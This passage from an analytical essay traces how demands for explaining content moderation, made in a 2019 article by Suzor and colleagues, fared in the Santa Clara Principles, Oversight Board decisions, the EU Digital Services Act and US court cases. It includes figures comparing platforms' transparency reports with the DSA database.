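Those 800 posts would also contain people's names, opinions and perhaps medical details, and some might be illegal to keep. Keller warns that the more detail a platform stores about a removal, the more likely the record is to identify someone. Suzor and colleagues discuss the safety of people who flag posts but not the privacy of people whose posts researchers would read. In *Outside the Black Box*, Leerssen (2024) finds the same difficulty in later proposals, which call for access to content but do not easily separate public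 from private speech.

Some ways of protecting privacy make the research harder. Researchers could work with anonymised posts, but without names and places they may be unable to tell a threat from a joke. A platform could let them run code on its own servers so that the data never leave. This works for counting flags, but it does not protect privacy if a person has to read the posts. It is probably best to let a limited number of approved researchers read samples under supervision, and to publish less sensitive records more widely. That arrangement would be less open to a diverse range of investigators than the authors wanted.

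### Single cases and whole systems

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers should concentrate on the decisions platforms make before any particular case arises, because a system this large and changeable can't be governed by correcting individual errors. Douek objects to regulators and scholars picturing moderation as something like a court that applies rules to one post after another, and to the accompanying assumption that platforms become accountable by giving each user a proper review.

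In the invented example, even if all 450 wronged users in the second group appealed and won, the platform would still wrongly remove about as many posts in the next three months. To stop this, the company would have to retrain its software or hire reviewers who know the language.

Douek's objection applies to part of the 2019 article. Suzor and colleagues base their case for better notices on the history of courts, where judges give public reasons to guard against arbitrary decisions. But they also write that understanding individual decisions is not enough to understand moderation as a system, which they wanted researchers to study. A Jotwell review of a draft of Douek's article lists disclosure of the underlying data and audits of whole systems among her remedies, so the two articles ask for similar things. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick's 2023 reply to Douek, suggests by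 its title that few scholars held the view Douek attacked, and the 2019 article is some evidence for that.

Notices to users can also support research on the moderation system. If a platform records the post, the rule, the source of the flag and the result each time it notifies a user, researchers can study those records together. Suzor and colleagues complained that platforms seldom provided notices in a form that allowed this.

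### Continuous observation

A set of records also goes out of date. Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, criticise the "snapshot logic" of most proposals for audits. Platforms keep changing their rules and software, users adapt, and machine-learning systems then learn from the users' new behaviour, so even a complete inspection in March could be out of date by June. Rieder and Hofmann therefore propose "observability", meaning that outsiders should have the data, skills and institutions to watch platforms continuously, in the public interest and with many kinds of expertise.

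One of their models is an agency within Germany's competition authority that requires petrol stations to report prices in real time, so that anyone can follow them through apps. Moderation is harder to monitor this way because removals, unlike prices, need interpretation. Another example is a project in which 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin before the 2017 German election. The plugin recorded their Google results for parties and candidates, so researchers could see what different people were shown without asking Google for data.

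Rieder and Hofmann say that observability is not a radical departure from transparency. It is close to what Suzor and colleagues asked for in 2019, when they called for research that followed platforms as their rules and design changed. Rieder and Hofmann also want to study how platforms rank and recommend posts, and how platforms affect housing, transport and elections. They are more specific about institutions too, and suggest a publicly funded European Platform Observatory.

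They also put more weight on the law. Facebook had set up a programme to give selected researchers data on elections, but delays and restrictions held it back, and the company could end such schemes at any time. Companies could also threaten legal action against researchers who collected data without their help. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to a New York University project whose volunteers used a browser plugin to record the political advertisements they saw.

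## From voluntary principles to European law, 2019 to 2026

Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the Santa Clara Principles, but many endorsed them publicly. The history on the Santa Clara Principles website lists Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. These names represent only nine companies, because three owners account for six of them. According to the same history, some companies made notable progress, but very few fully met the principles' demands.

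Up to this point, the influence of the research behind the 2019 article is easy to document. Suzor and colleagues write that the principles drew partly on their preliminary findings, and the companies endorsed the principles by name. But the endorsements are weak evidence that the companies changed their behaviour, and new laws and bad press were also pushing them to disclose more.

### The 2021 revision

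In 2020 and 2021 a larger coalition rewrote the principles after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals. Its history gives several reasons. Only a few groups had taken part in 2018, and allies, particularly in the Global South, had raised concerns. Platforms put more effort into explaining decisions to users in some markets than in others. They had started demoting posts as well as removing them, and some suspended appeals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2019 article may have influenced the revision, but the history does not mention it and there is no record that it did.

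Several additions in the 2021 version of the Santa Clara Principles address problems that the article raised. The new version covers demotion and asks companies to tell users which government body, if any, was involved in a decision. Companies may choose not to notify users in some cases, such as spam, but should set out these exceptions in their published rules. This would partly reconcile the article's two positions on shadowbans. Companies should also report appeals and reversals, which the 2018 list left out, and the languages and locations of their moderators.

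The coalition also suggested counting flags that come from bots. This would do little to help the Turkish user who blamed "cyber agents", because the count would exclude flags from paid people.

The principles largely omit the article's main request. The coalition still wanted figures in a regular report and encouraged companies to admit outside auditors, but it did not ask for records of individual decisions. It also wrote that the principles were not meant as a template for regulation.

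### The Oversight Board and the "specific rule"

Suzor has meanwhile been able to press Meta directly through the Oversight Board. The Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* page still listed him in December 2026, and the Oversight Board (2026) credited him and two staff members with leading the work on a report that July. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

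One of the Oversight Board's first recommendations matched one in the article. In January 2021 the Board told Facebook to restore a post containing a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels. Facebook had apparently not told the user which of its Community Standards the post broke. The Board recommended that Facebook always give users its reasons, "including the specific rule Facebook is enforcing".

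In *Case on a Nazi quote*, Meta reworded this as a recommendation to tell users which Community Standard it was enforcing. Meta said it had fixed the mistake and would name at least the standard. But a standard can contain many rules, and naming only the standard would not have helped a user in another early case. The Oversight Board found that Facebook had told that user that a post broke the hate speech standard, but not that the reason was a slur against a nationality.

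The Oversight Board made much the same recommendation in at least four early cases. In an undated table of Meta's responses, it rates all four as partly implemented. The Board also asked Facebook to publish error rates by country and language for each standard, so the public could see whether mistakes affected minorities more. This request came closest of the early recommendations to what the article called for across the whole system, but the Board lists it only as "progress reported".

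In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about the permanent closure of an account. It upheld the closure because the owner had posted images of a journalist's face behind a bullseye. But *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) criticised how Meta explains its penalties. One Meta page said that a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, while another said ten. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who did not understand why Meta was closing their accounts or thought that the reason was wrong. Like the 380 reports, these comments can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it persisted.

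The Board wrote that users are entitled to know which rule they broke and what part governments and automation played. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered this as guidance to the industry and made no formal recommendation to Meta.

Suzor's membership of the Board makes it plausible that the article contributed to this. It is hard to say how much, because the Board decides collectively and lawyers had argued for reasoned decisions long before 2019.

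### What European law took up

The Digital Services Act (DSA) required several of the measures that Suzor and colleagues had requested. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and it became law in October 2022. The DSA resembles the article and the Santa Clara Principles, but its drafters could have drawn on earlier European law instead. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act already required large platforms to publish reports on complaints about illegal content and to give reasons for their decisions. A 2019 EU regulation gave businesses that sell through platforms the right to a "statement of reasons" when a platform restricts or suspends them. The Commission had proposed that regulation in April 2018, a month before Suzor and colleagues submitted their article. The 2021 revision of the Santa Clara Principles came too late to shape the Commission's proposal for the DSA, but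 Parliament and the member states were still amending the text.

If TikTok removes a video in the EU for breaking its rules, it must send the uploader a statement of reasons, then submit that statement, without personal data, to the public DSA Transparency Database. It must also count the removal in its transparency report. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, publish these reports every six months.

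| Request in the 2019 article | What the DSA requires | How far it meets the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the post | Article 17: the facts behind the decision, in enough detail for the user to contest it | Mostly; it does not expressly require a link or an extract |
| Name the rule and explain the breach | Article 17: both | Fully |
| Tell users about hidden posts | Article 17: a statement for demotion and other limits on visibility | Fully, except for deceptive bulk advertising |
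| Explain how the post came up for review | Article 17: whether someone reported it, and whether software detected it | Partly; it does not generally require the platform to name a government that flagged it |
| Describe the moderators | Articles 15 and 42: training and, for the largest platforms, staff numbers, qualifications and languages | Partly; nothing on age, race, gender or nationality |
| Show how consistent decisions are | Articles 15 and 42: error rates for software, and results of complaints | Partly; no error rate for human reviewers |
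| Release records of individual decisions | Article 24(5): the public database | Partly; the records do not include the posts |
| Open the system to researchers | Article 40: access for approved projects | Partly; only the largest services, and only for risks in the EU |

The law is strongest on notifying users. The text published by the Council of the European Union includes demotion in content moderation, so a platform can no longer lawfully shadowban most users in the EU without telling them. Of the gaps in the law, the lack of demographic data on reviewers probably matters least, since the largest platforms must report their reviewers' languages.

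The DSA's geographic scope leaves a larger gap. The law protects people and businesses in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so the Turkish user would still have no right to a statement of reasons. It also doesn't create the institutions that Suzor and colleagues had hoped would support research around the world.

### What the disclosures showed

Early studies of the database found it hard to use. Papaevangelou and Votta, who studied 439 million statements, noted the missing language field. Researchers also found that platforms mostly cited their terms of service without specifying the provision. Users may have received more detail than the database shows, but outsiders could not check whether platforms were naming the rule.

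The Commission then introduced common templates for transparency reports, and the first reports to use them covered the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared these reports with all 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the same six months. Most of the statements concerned actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms. The reports and the statements should give roughly the same number of these actions.

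| Platform | Own-initiative actions in the database (millions) | Own-initiative actions in the report (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
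| X | none | 20.87 |

YouTube's two figures for advertisements nearly match, but its report contains about 176 times as many other actions as the database does. Wrong labels can't explain most of this gap, because advertisements made up 94 percent of YouTube's statements, which leaves about 3 million for everything else, a tenth of the number in the report. Spam might account for some of the rest, because the DSA does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising. The published figures do not show how much of the gap is spam.

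The two sources also differ on flags. X reported 388,095 actions taken after users or organisations notified it of illegal content, but the database contains none. Snapchat reported 2,961 such actions, but the database contains about 1.76 million. Researchers can't correct for the error because they can't predict even its direction.

The article's question of whether software or a person made a decision also remains hard to answer. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, although it acted on posts almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X also submitted nothing on 52 days, and half of its statements arrived more than a month after the decision.

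The new reports include error rates for moderation software, which Suzor and colleagues could not get in 2018. Facebook reported that its software classified 100 percent of all posts correctly (accuracy), that 96 percent of the posts it picked out broke a rule (precision), and that it found 52 percent of all rule-breaking posts (recall).

Recall, precision and accuracy can differ widely for the same software. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them along with 2 harmless posts. Its recall is 52 percent, and its precision is 52 out of 54, or 96 percent. Its accuracy is 99.995 percent, because it classified 999,950 of the million posts correctly, even though it missed nearly half of the violations. When violations are rare, accuracy is almost useless for judging how well the software works.

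YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. The first figure would mean that its software missed almost every violation by users, which is hard to believe. YouTube may have calculated the two figures in different ways.

A breakdown by language would have been the most useful for studying bias, and the largest platforms have to provide one. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Since the platforms calculate these rates themselves, outsiders would still need a sample of posts to check them.

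### Why the records cannot settle questions of bias

Even if every platform filled in the database perfectly, researchers could not tell from it whether the platforms' decisions were fair. If one person posts a slur, another quotes it to complain about having received it, and software removes both posts, the two records could be identical, both listing text, hate speech, terms of service, automated detection and automated decision. The second removal is probably a mistake, but only someone who can read the post would know. Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers cannot connect a record to a particular post or user.

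The records also leave out everything the platform did not remove. Suppose researchers somehow learned that a platform had removed three times as many posts by supporters of one party as by supporters of another. The platform might be biased, or the first group might break the rules three times as often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need similar posts by both groups, including ones that stayed up.

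The records have other uses even without the posts. Trujillo and colleagues found YouTube's missing actions by comparing two disclosures about the same period, which nobody could do when companies published only totals.

### Access for researchers, and enforcement

Answering questions of bias therefore depends heavily on Article 40, which gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms. They can ask a platform for data that is public on its site, which includes posts that stayed up but not posts the platform has deleted. They can also apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. The regulator checks their independence and data security, and whether the project concerns systemic risks in the EU. If it approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or the security of its service.

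This is narrower than what Suzor and colleagues wanted, because a regulator has to approve each project in advance.

The second route has also been slow to open. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms. Trujillo and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found substantial barriers to access before those rules took effect, and work from 2026 that found a persistent gap between what platforms know and what academics can learn.

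The Commission has started to enforce researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made this data too hard for researchers to obtain. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data, and the others concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

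Trujillo and colleagues write that several of the Commission's proceedings against major platforms involve alleged transparency failures. But the fine against X did not concern its statements of reasons, so it did not establish what a platform risks by submitting incomplete records.

### The American objection

In the United States, a duty to explain moderation may violate the right to free speech. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain individual removals to users. A federal appeals court blocked Florida's requirement in 2022. The law let users claim up to $100,000 over an inadequate explanation, and the court thought a platform facing millions of such claims might leave up posts it would otherwise remove. Another appeals court upheld the Texas requirement.

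In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid. The majority regarded a platform's selection of posts for its feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden that expression. The burden of explaining each decision therefore matters legally as well as practically. A short automated notice with a link and a rule, close to the article's simplest recommendation, would be easier to defend than the "thorough" rationale that Florida demanded.

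*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large platforms to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. A federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. In 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

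The ruling is a serious obstacle to an American version of the DSA's transparency reports, since even a count of removals for hate speech depends on how the company defines the term. It is less clearly an obstacle to giving researchers the removed posts, because they could apply their own definition and the company would not have to state an opinion. Neither court decided whether a state could require companies to share the posts.
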